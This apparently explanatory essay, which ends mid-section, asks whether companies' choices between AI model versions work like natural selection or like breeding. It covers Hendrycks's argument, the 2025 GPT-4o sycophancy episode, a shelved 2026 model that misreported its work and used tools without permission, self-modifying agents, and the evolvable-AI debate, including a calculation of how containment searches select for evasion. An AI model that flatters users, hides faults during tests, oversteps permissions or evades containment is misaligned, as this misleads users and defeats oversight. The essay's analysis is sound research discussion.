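People decide which of these model versions to copy, so this is breeder selection. The dispute is about whether competition between companies still pushes it towards the same results as uncontrolled selection, including systems that act against people's interests.

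### From one version to the next

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Developers start with a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers first adjust the weights using examples of ideal answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts and several reward signals rate the answers on such things as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. This training changes the weights to make highly rated answers more likely.

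For each update, developers test many small adjustments to this process separately, then combine them into one candidate model. The candidate goes through automated tests, safety checks and trials by experienced staff. Finally, a small number of users try it in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old version.

| Step | What comes from earlier versions | What people design or change |
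|---|---|---|
| Starting a new base model | Data, code and network designs that worked before, but no weights | Size, new data, new designs |
| Starting an update | The weights of the existing base model | The training that follows |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers, some of which earlier models wrote | New examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Most of the reward signals | New signals and the importance of each |
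| Testing | Most of the tests, including their blind spots | New tests, often after a failure |
| Running copies for users | All the weights, exactly | Standing instructions that precede each conversation |

Only the last row resembles the copying of a nanodevice's instructions, and it supplies almost no heritable variation, because a company can verify each copy with a checksum and the next version does not descend from a damaged copy. The useful variation is among the candidates, and one generation is the step from a version to its successor.

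AI models have had few of these generations. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. At that rate, the 768 generations in the earlier example of a 3% advantage would take about 150 years.

How much a version inherits depends on how its makers build it. An update that starts from the same base model and uses the same reward signals should closely resemble its predecessor. A new base model starts from random weights, so any resemblance must come from reused data and methods. A habit such as flattering the user can still carry over, because old models may write some of the new model's example answers, or because the same reward signal favours flattery again.

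### Hendrycks's argument

The idea that machines evolve is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. As *The Selfish Machine* recounts, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. The most detailed modern argument comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

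Hendrycks begins by arguing that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary, because several companies build them and customers adapt them to different tasks. New systems resemble old ones, because developers reuse successful designs, data and training environments even when they train a system from scratch. And people adopt, copy and imitate some systems more than others. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers, where the success of Google's Chrome led Microsoft to replace Internet Explorer with Edge, which is built on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

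Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. He lists several traits that could help a system spread, including being useful or only appearing to be. If people reward a model for answers they believe to be right, it may learn to tell them what they want to hear. A system that is hard to switch off is more likely to stay in use. Weak rules can also be an advantage, because an agent whose instructions amount to "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, and may earn its owner more money.

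Companies could refuse to build such systems, but Hendrycks expects those that refuse to fall behind their competitors. He expects firms that check every decision an AI makes to lose business to firms that don't. He sees the same tendency in the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later programs learned on their own and performed better, but even their makers did not fully understand them.

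This history indicates that developers will give up transparency for performance. But they did so by deliberately switching to a different method, which is one-step selection among methods rather than a gradual build-up of selfishness over many versions.

In an appendix, Hendrycks answers the objection that people, not nature, do the selecting. He replies that competition largely dictates what people select. He writes that anyone who considers natural selection negligible must argue either that it will not occur or that it will be weak. The second argument requires showing that AI systems will adapt slowly, that there will be few different ones and that there will be little competition.

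Selection for selfishness could also be weak for other reasons. If selfish systems are no more popular than others, the covariance in Price's equation is zero, so competition between many fast-changing systems does not favor selfishness. Weak inheritance also limits how much selfishness can build up. If versions keep only a tenth of their predecessors' departure from the baseline, the accumulated gain is only a ninth of the shift from one round of selection. This would still meet Hendrycks's inheritance condition, which requires only some similarity between one version and the next.

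His appendix also gives a stricter set of conditions, adapted from Godfrey-Smith, under which selection is certain to change a trait. One is that offspring retain the variation "without developmental bias". Developers deliberately introduce such a bias when they train each version to differ from the last in whatever they disliked. In Price's equation, this bias belongs to the transmission term, which can outweigh selection. The stricter conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so selection may still act on AI models that don't meet them, but the direction in which the average moves isn't guaranteed.

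Hendrycks accepts that the intensity of selection is the open question. He expects it to be high because millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. Systems that modify themselves might reach those numbers, but a company that releases five versions a year will release 400 in eighty years.

### Breeding instead of natural selection

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2024) agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that these conditions are too weak to predict what kind of system will result. They use a scale from Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that places each case of evolution somewhere between marginal and fully Darwinian, or "paradigmatic".

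The scale has several dimensions. In a paradigmatic case, copying is accurate but not perfect, variation is plentiful, and small changes usually have small effects on fitness. Success also depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck or circumstances. Computer viruses that never mutate are marginal cases, as are empires, which can grow at each other's expense but have nothing like offspring.

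AI models are far from clear-cut cases of natural selection in several respects. Their designers choose many of the changes and can alter a great deal at once. A model's success depends partly on its own features and partly on which company owns it. For example, a new version of ChatGPT's model gets an enormous number of users as soon as OpenAI installs it, before any of them has judged it.

Boudry and Friederich also point out that ideas spread between companies, so a model inherits features from many sources and not just its direct predecessors. They argue that natural selection "loses traction" as lines of descent become tangled. This is only partly right. Sharing makes rival models more alike, which leaves less variation to select from, but it also lets a successful feature spread without one company's models having to displace the others. For example, a training method that happened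 to encourage flattery could reach every major model within one generation if companies copied it.

Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is whether selection is blind or guided. They compare AI development to domestication, which biologists usually define by who controls reproduction. Breeders have selected most dogs for meekness and obedience, and people often kill dogs that attack someone, or at least prevent them from breeding. This selection meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it produces the opposite of selfishness. Similarly, people decided that GPT-5 should follow GPT-4, and they can favour models that are friendly and obedient.

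Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI meets a broad definition, which includes dog breeding, and then predicts the results of a narrow one, in which nobody guides the selection. His definition of selfishness is also broad. He says that AI systems that take over people's jobs often behave selfishly, even if they don't intend to. In the same sense, one could say that a cocker spaniel's genes use floppy ears to manipulate breeders. Boudry and Friederich write that this is not strictly wrong, but that it doesn't imply that spaniels seek power.

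The comparison with dogs is only partly reassuring. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill, which would be domesticated but not safe. Boudry adds, in a summary of the paper, that even thousands of years of breeding have not removed all wolf traits from dogs. He thinks that AI models should have no instinct for self-preservation. They have an advantage over dogs here because they do not descend from wild ancestors that had to survive.

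### Can customers breed safe models?

Domestication protects people only if breeders are free to choose what they want. Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks's point about competition with examples from other industries. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust and governments enforce standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

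Hendrycks cites aviation too, but as an argument for regulation. He notes that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years, under an agency that must approve each aircraft design. He also warns that aviation rules "are written in blood", meaning that regulators learned from crashes.

The two sides agree that competition does not have to make products dangerous, but disagree about whether the pressures that made aircraft safe will also apply to AI. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has many more uses than a reactor or an aircraft, and therefore many more ways to go wrong. Another difference is that passengers can recognise a crash and do not want one, whereas users may not notice that a model has misled them, and may enjoy a model that flatters them.

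The March 2026 Marginal Revolution blog post *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* accepts this point about flattery. A model in effect reproduces when its customers are happy, because the company earns money to make more models like it. This favours usefulness but also sycophancy. Military buyers would favour obedience. The post concludes that these pressures are relatively benign and that the main danger is people who give evil orders.

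Such pressures probably work more slowly through market share, since efficient firms in most industries displace their competitors only gradually. A company can respond much faster by using customers' reactions to choose which of its own model versions to release.

### When breeders misjudge what they select

Boudry and Friederich themselves raise the objection that breeders do not always get what they want. Developers cannot read a neural network's behaviour from its weights, so they may choose versions without understanding them. One might then call their selection effectively blind.

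Boudry and Friederich reply that farmers also bred crops for thousands of years without knowing how inheritance works. Their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when a dormant gene became active again and made some potato varieties poisonous. Plant breeders still use radiation to cause random mutations and keep the plants they like. They conclude that such ignorance makes mistakes more likely but does not make selection blind in the way that favours selfishness.

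This is a good reply to the claim that every mistake leads to selfishness. A breeder's random errors push a trait up as often as down, and largely cancel out. But some errors consistently push a trait in the same direction. Breeders who chose dogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe, because the two traits go together. If models with an unwanted trait tend to score higher on the measure a company uses to judge them, each choice will tend to increase that trait.

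A model might also influence the score on purpose. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen, which installed software that reduced its cars' emissions only during official tests. A model that recognised a test could behave well until it was released. Selection would then favour models that hide unwanted behaviour over those that display it.

Boudry and Friederich answer that a model which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the explanation is circular. For selection to cause the selfishness, each version would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever noticing and responding effectively. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this.

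The charge of circularity is fair if the question is where selfishness comes from. But training could produce a little selfishness for other reasons, and companies could then preserve or increase it by choosing between versions. Boudry and Friederich do not rule out a disaster arising this way, but they would attribute it to natural selection only if the trait had built up gradually.

Boudry takes natural selection seriously as a danger. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls it a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, both in biology and in computers. Three researchers challenged his and Friederich's reassurances in the journal PNAS in 2026, and he replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* But much of that exchange concerns AI systems that could evolve without human oversight.

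### The best of sixteen

A simple calculation gives an idea of how far repeated choices could shift an unwanted trait. Suppose a company trains 16 candidates and releases the one with the highest score, such as the average rating from users. The score has a correlation of 0.3 with the trait, and both follow a normal distribution. The highest of 16 random scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the correlation gives the expected change in the trait:

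1.77 × 0.3 ≈ 0.53 standard deviations.

A version at this level has more of the trait than 70% of the candidates. In any single round, though, the company would still have about a 29% chance of releasing a version with less of the trait than average.

The effect of several rounds of selection depends on inheritance. If each new set of candidates starts from the level of the last release and varies as widely as before, five rounds raise the trait by 5 × 0.53 = 2.65 standard deviations, a level that only about one in 250 of the original candidates reached. If nothing is heritable, every set of candidates starts from the original average, so picking the best of 16 always gives a release about 0.53 standard deviations above that average.

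For cases in between, h is again the inherited fraction and S is the shift from one round. After n rounds, the released version is S(1 + h + h² + … + hⁿ⁻¹) above the original average, which approaches S / (1 − h). This limit is S higher than the earlier formula, hS / (1 − h), because that formula is for offspring before the next round of selection.

| Inherited fraction (h) | After one round | After five rounds | Limit after many rounds |
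|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 2.17 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 2.65 | None |

Five rounds of selection are too few to build a complex feature. Choosing one of 16 candidates supplies at most four bits of selection, so a feature that takes 300 bits to specify would need at least 75 rounds. At five releases a year, that would take at least fifteen years, even if every choice served that one feature. Flattery needs less selection because models can already flatter, and selection only has to make them do it more often.

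The number of candidates matters less than the correlation. With a correlation of 0.3, the first round raises the trait by 0.75 standard deviations if there are 100 candidates and by 0.97 if there are 1,000. With a correlation of 0.6, it raises the trait by 1.06 standard deviations with only 16 candidates.

Companies also select among small adjustments before they have a finished candidate. Suppose developers test twenty adjustments and keep the ten or so that improve the score. If an adjustment's effect on the score again has a correlation of 0.3 with its effect on the trait, each one they keep raises the trait by an average of 0.24 times the typical effect of an adjustment, and ten together raise it by 2.4 times that effect. The combination could therefore be noticeably worse even if each adjustment looked harmless in its own test.

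A company can push the trait the other way if it can measure it. Suppose it adds a test whose result has a correlation of 0.5 with the trait, subtracts the result from each candidate's score and releases the candidate with the highest total. If the score and the test are related only through the trait, the trait falls by 0.27 standard deviations instead of rising by 0.53. However, the winner's score is only 1.15 standard deviations above average, instead of 1.77. A competitor that skipped the test would release a more popular model, which is the pressure that worries Hendrycks. If the models hid the trait so well that the test result was unrelated to it, the trait would still rise by 0.37 standard deviations.

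These figures are illustrations, since nobody has published the correlations for real models. The correlation may also change as the trait grows. For example, users might like a little flattery but find a lot of it irritating, in which case selection by user ratings would eventually reduce it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o went wrong in much this way. The company released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised that this could be dangerous, for example for people who turn to ChatGPT with mental health problems.

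OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of a user's earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

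None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and nobody had asked the expert testers to look for it. The automated tests mostly gave good results, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable test results over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

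By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, which reduced the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

Training created the extra sycophancy by changing the weights so that the kinds of answers users liked became more common. Training can do this much more effectively than a choice between finished versions, because the decision to release the update or keep the old version supplied at most one bit of selection, while 100,000 clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button could supply up to 100,000 bits. If one treats the update as the offspring of the earlier version, the whole increase belongs to the transmission term in Price's equation.

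OpenAI's choice of version determined how many people encountered the new behaviour. Suppose 1% of users had the update during the A/B test. If OpenAI had then rejected it, the other 99% would never have seen it. Instead, OpenAI released the update, which replaced the old version almost everywhere within two days. If we treat the copies that serve users as the population, this was extremely strong selection, and the withdrawal a few days later was equally strong selection in the opposite direction.

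The case supports Hendrycks's 2023 prediction that rewarding models for pleasing people would encourage sycophancy. User approval favoured sycophancy twice, first as a reward signal in training and then in the A/B test. Because both relied on user approval, the A/B test was a poor check on the training. The case also gives some support to the domestication argument, since the company, acting as breeder, noticed its mistake within days and reversed it.

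Withdrawing a version does not remove the reward signals that shaped it, so later models could still inherit something from the mistake unless OpenAI also changed its training methods. The company announced that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. Such tests lower the inherited fraction for sycophancy, since developers can correct it in each new version before release.

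### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI faced a similar choice and decided the other way. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) that the company was scrapping the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns during internal tests. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

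The most detailed report is *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, in the Wall Street Journal. Zeff (2026) writes that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it did worse than its predecessor in two kinds of alignment test, which measure how well a model does what people want. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

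The second fault may be closely related to the improvement. A model that seldom asks for permission will finish more tasks without help, so models that overstep their instructions could score higher on task completion. If so, the score and the unwanted trait are positively correlated, as in the example of the 16 candidates, and a company that looked only at the score would tend to release such models.

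OpenAI considered both capability and alignment results, and gave up a more capable product because of the alignment tests. Boudry and Friederich expect this kind of selection from breeders, and it happened despite strong competition. In 2025, by contrast, the company had favourable numbers and only its testers' vague impressions against them, which are much easier to dismiss than a measured decline in honesty.

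But this is only one decision by one company, and Zeff describes it as a rare case. It also concerned faults that the tests could detect. A model that was dishonest with users but behaved well in tests would have had a better chance of release than GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer, and expected them to be even more capable. Those models may still inherit much from GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved. If developers reuse the training methods that made Astra better at working alone, they may also reproduce its tendency to act without permission, and would then have to train or select against it again.

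## AI systems that copy and alter themselves

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because its staff decide which model versions to copy. An AI system that could access its own weights and other computers might copy itself without their approval. To evolve, such systems would first need a source of differences between copies, because copying alone produces almost none.

A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each is a file of 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes. If a computer copied one bit in 10¹⁵ wrong, about one copy in 60 would contain an error. A hash like the one proposed for nanodevices would reveal the error, and the computer could copy the file again. A million checked copies are therefore identical. Some may multiply faster because they run on better machines, but natural selection can't favor some weights over others when every copy has the same ones.

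The check matters because neural networks tolerate small errors. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight changes it by less than 1%, which would hardly affect a model with a trillion weights. Flipping a bit that sets the scale can make the weight enormous and ruin the model. Without checks, many altered copies would still work and pass on their alterations, as programs in Avida do.

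### Goals that stay fixed

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, would allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Human rulers die and their successors want other things, but an AI system does not age, and error-correcting codes can preserve it exactly. The institution could also store the original system and regularly restore a fresh copy to check whether the systems doing the daily work still served the original goals.

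Any error-correcting code eventually fails, but the expected wait grows much faster than the storage required. Suppose radiation flips one in a million stored bits each year, and once a year a computer compares several copies of the trillion-weight model and takes a majority vote on each bit. With five copies, the vote gets one bit wrong about every 6,000 years. With seven copies, this happens about once every 1.8 billion years, and with nine, about once every 500 trillion years.

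Fixed weights may not keep a system's goals fixed. The same weights can produce unexpected actions in new circumstances, and a system that learns from experience no longer matches the stored original. Restoring the original limits this drift, but the restored copy then has to make judgments about conditions it has never encountered. A rival whose AI systems kept improving might also displace an institution that kept its own fixed, which would be selection between institutions rather than within one.

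If lock-in succeeded, inherited traits would persist almost forever and no new variants would arise, so selection could never remove a harmful goal that the founders had stored by mistake.

### Where heritable variation comes from

Most heritable variation among models comes from training. In fine-tuning, a developer continues to train an existing model on new examples, and every later copy inherits the altered weights. In merging, a developer combines several fine-tuned models, usually by averaging their weights.

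An agent, meaning a model together with a program that lets it use tools, can also pass on its prompt, which contains its standing instructions, and its memory, where it saves notes. If an agent writes a note after a failure, all its copies can inherit the lesson. A page of 2,000 letters is about a billionth of the size of a two-terabyte model, but it can change what the agent does far more than flipping a bit in the weights would.

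Some researchers define inheritance even more broadly. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each trained model as an organism and counts a shared network design, training recipe or dataset as inheritance from a parent.

Merging resembles sexual reproduction, which Freitas and Merkle wanted to keep out of nanodevices. Gilestro (2026) tested the comparison on simulations and real networks in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*. When he merged language models that had specialised in different skills, the merged models outperformed all their parents. Louis attributed the same advantage to recombination in the nanodevice debate, because it can combine improvements from separate lines in one descendant.

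How the parents combine makes a great difference. If a new model learns from the average of two parents' outputs, and only one parent has a certain skill, the new model inherits that skill at half strength. After ten such crosses with models that lack the skill, about a thousandth of it is left. Darwin's critic Fleeming Jenkin raised the same objection to natural selection when biologists still believed that offspring blend their parents' features. Gilestro found that the benefit of having several parents survives if each parent keeps its strongest contribution. He also found that models lose the ability to merge when they have learned conflicting conventions, but not when they have merely drifted apart.

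Models also inherit through text, since developers often train new models on what older ones wrote. This can change a line of models without any selection. In Gilestro's simplest case, each model learns from n samples of its parent's output. A rare fact or skill that happens not to appear in the sample is gone. Let diversity be the chance that two random samples of a model's output differ. After t generations, the expected diversity is

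H₀(1 − 1/n)ᵗ,

where H₀ is the diversity at the start. With 200 samples per generation, half of it disappears in about 138 generations. Biologists call this genetic drift. If each model has one successor, there are no competing variants, so the whole loss belongs to the transmission term in Price's equation, like the wear of tools in Kowald's probes.

Adding real data in each generation stops the decline, and surprisingly little is enough. If developers add m real samples to a much larger number of inherited ones, diversity settles at about

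2m / (2m + 1)

of its level in the real data. One real sample per generation preserves two-thirds and ten preserve 95%, however many inherited samples there are. Rare items need much more. To have even a 63% chance of including something that appears once in 10,000 real samples, developers must add about 10,000 real samples in every generation.

Real networks can lose variety faster or more slowly than the formula predicts. In Gilestro's tests, an image generator concentrated on its most common kinds of image and went from thirty kinds to one within fifteen generations. When about 10% of its training data was real, it kept all thirty. Two other networks lost variety more slowly than predicted because they assigned some probability to things absent from their training data.

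### Families of models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models for others to copy and alter. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the family relations of the site's 1.86 million models. One family descends from an IBM language model and has 147 members over five generations. The IBM model has 18 direct offspring. Five are fine-tuned versions, and the rest are compressed copies that store each weight with fewer bits. Only two of the 18 have offspring of their own.

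The researchers compared the short descriptions that accompany the models, treating each description as the model's DNA. Models from the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more alike than either was to the parent, which random mutation cannot easily explain. Suppose a parent has ten features and each of two offspring changes two at random. Each offspring then shares eight features with the parent but only about 6.4 with its sibling. If both make the same two changes, they share all ten features with each other and still only eight with the parent.

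Developers did tend to make the same changes. In 15% of about 320,000 cases, they gave the offspring a different licence from its parent's. The new licence was usually more permissive, and sometimes appeared to breach the parent's terms. They changed the listed task in 23% of cases. If these rates stayed constant, 44% of lines would still have the original licence after five generations, and 27% would still have the original task.

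Such features are far less durable than genes, but they are also weak evidence of how a model behaves. The descriptions list fewer languages from one generation to the next and shift towards English, but a developer may have dropped French from the list without checking whether the model could still write it. Two models with the same description may also have very different weights.

The shift towards English could be selection, if English-only models attract more developers and so leave more offspring, or it could belong to the transmission term, if developers fine-tune multilingual models for English. The strong direction of the changes from parent to offspring suggests transmission. Measuring selection would require comparing how many descendants otherwise similar models leave, and the fame of the company that published them would affect those numbers.

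### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In most of these families, a person makes each change, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the AI system writes its own successor. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical machine that rewrites its code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

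The experiment began with one coding agent, which consisted of an existing language model, whose weights never changed, and a program that let the model run commands and edit files. In each round, a fixed procedure picked a parent from an archive of agents. The parent examined records of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its program. The new agent entered the archive if it ran and could still edit code. It then took coding tests, and its score affected how often it became a parent.

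The program is therefore the part that varies and is inherited. An agent with a score of 50% is roughly 2.5 times as likely to become a parent as one with 20%, if both have the same number of offspring. No agent ever leaves the archive, and each offspring an agent already has lowers its chance of becoming a parent again, so that weaker lines can also reproduce. Natural selection has no rule that holds back fast-dividing bacteria so that slower ones can reproduce.

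After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

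This was cumulative selection. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, one bad change made later progress harder. When the first agent made all the changes, improvement soon tapered off. Twice, an agent scored worse than its parent but had descendants that outscored all their predecessors, much as a harmful mutation in Avida led to EQU. The improvements also carried over to a newer language model, with which the original program scored 19% and the evolved program 59.5%.

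Avida needed an average of about 12 million programs per population, while the Darwin Gödel Machine made 80. It needed so few because a language model that could already program designed every change, leaving selection to determine which designs to build on.

People also chose the tests used for selection and wrote the procedure for picking parents, which the agents could not alter. The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits, and Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour. They warn, though, that if the tests omit something important, such as safety, the process could make a fault worse with each generation, as in the example of the company that repeatedly releases the best of 16 candidates.

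The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants perform (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026). In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, Wen (2026) concludes that such systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making further ones. He does not find that the published studies establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

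### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher warned that developments like these could lead to evolution beyond human control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They describe a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and nobody controls it. They expect the ecosystem scenario to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, as uncontrolled selection did in Tierra.

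Szathmáry is known for his work on major transitions in evolution, such as the one from single cells to bodies made of many cells. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in almost four billion years. The three researchers think evolvable AI could become another.

An AI system would not have to be very intelligent to manipulate people. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement on the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates far more intelligent animals. It also argues that breeding is less safe for AI than for livestock, because farmers selected cows for milk, which does not help a cow escape, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might help them escape.

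Boudry replies that developers have selected chess programs for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so its skill gives it no means of escape. An agent that can run commands on a computer is closer to what Müller and colleagues have in mind. Boudry also argues that intelligence brings no wish to escape, which he thinks could come only from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. This overlooks training, which can produce traits nobody intended, as when a single update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic.

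### Does containment select for evasion?

Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect attempt to contain an evolving AI system will select for the ability to evade containment, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The strength of this effect can be calculated. Suppose security staff regularly search for unwanted copies and remove those they find, and a rare variant is half as likely to be removed as an ordinary copy. Between searches, all survivors multiply equally fast.

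| Ordinary copies removed per search | Evasive copies removed per search | Growth in the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies per search | Searches until a variant that starts at one in a million is in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.06-fold | 256 |
| 50% | 25% | 1.5-fold | 35 |
| 90% | 45% | 5.5-fold | 9 |
| 99% | 49.5% | 50-fold | 4 |
| 99.9% | 49.95% | 500-fold | 3 |

A more thorough search for copies to remove selects more strongly for evasion. A weak search is not safer, however, because a thorough one leaves fewer copies in which a new variant could arise and may remove the first evasive copy before it multiplies.

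The argument also requires inherited differences in evasiveness. If all the copies are identical, the ones that survive a search do so by luck, for instance because their computers were switched off that day. They and their offspring are as easy to find as the copies that were removed. Checking each copy for errors would therefore prevent resistance from evolving, however often people repeated the search.

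However, an AI system could produce the differences itself by working out why other copies had disappeared and changing its own program. Müller and colleagues stress that AI systems can inherit acquired features and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations. In that case, evasion could increase even without selection, and selection would then spread the most successful changes.

Boudry accepts that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be very hard to eliminate, noting that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. He expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe, because people have fought computer viruses for decades without disaster and well-behaved AI systems could help track down the others. But the comparison with viruses is weaker than it looks, because programmers had to write nearly every useful new feature of a virus, while an AI system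 that can program could write its own.

A reader of Boudry's essay supported him by pointing out that animals that escape from breeders differ from wild ones. Feral dogs still wag their tails because they descend from animals that people selected for tameness. An escaped AI model would likewise begin with the features its developers gave it. How long those features lasted would depend on how accurately the model copied itself and what helped it spread.

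### Boudry's letter and the reply

Boudry also replied in a letter to PNAS, a shorter version of his essay. His main objection is that everything the paper describes still fits the breeder scenario. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people's tests largely determine which agents reproduce. This is a fair description of the 2025 experiment, but it would be less accurate for a system that could rewrite the tests or the rule for choosing parents.

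The two sides disagree more about open models, which anyone can copy and modify. Müller and colleagues think the presence of so many users, hobbyists and competitors makes the situation more like an ecosystem than a farm. A company may select for obedience, but a social media platform may then select for whatever holds people's attention, and a criminal for skill at carrying out attacks. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people bred medieval crops without central direction, and their different tastes produced many varieties. If a model is addictive because somebody wanted it to be, he blames that person, as with cigarettes.

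The Hugging Face data do not fully match either position. People made the changes deliberately, as Boudry would expect. But thousands of developers, without coordinating, mostly changed licences and languages in the same direction, so having many developers does not guarantee variety. If a harmful feature were convenient or profitable for most of them, they could all move towards it.

According to Boudry, deception in AI systems would count as evolved only if deceptive systems outcompeted honest ones over many generations, and if the deceptiveness were heritable and improved their chances of reproducing. He thinks deception currently lowers those chances, since companies retrain models that show it.

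In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. They also argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because developers increasingly have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour alone, and such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

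If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times in 10,000 uses. At that rate, a billion uses could produce 300,000 failures. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a billion uses would take about three billion tests without a failure.

Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* by returning to his and Friederich's point that farmers bred crops without knowing how inheritance works. He rejects the precautionary principle because it leaves out the harm done by going without a technology, as when governments suspended a Covid vaccine over blood clots that the disease itself caused far more often. He allows that a principle limited to catastrophic and irreversible risks might be reasonable.

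He also argues that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it succeeds. A moth's survival does depend on deception, since birds eat the moths whose camouflage fails. His argument may hold for a single conversation, but not for model versions, because a company is more likely to release a version that hides its faults in tests and to build later versions from it.

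Müller and colleagues add that AI models have already copied themselves in tests, but they describe this copying as "not yet a consequence of evolution". A reader of Boudry's second essay cited an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Such an escape contradicts Boudry's statement that AI has been under total domestication for its entire existence. It would start evolution only if the escaped model made copies that differed and multiplied at different rates. Identical copies could still do great damage by spreading, like Bostrom's nanodevices without a stop mechanism.

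Boudry disagrees with the trio on other points but supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Müller and colleagues want humans to keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems. Such control would be hard to apply to open models, which people have already copied onto their own computers.

### When a system becomes a lineage

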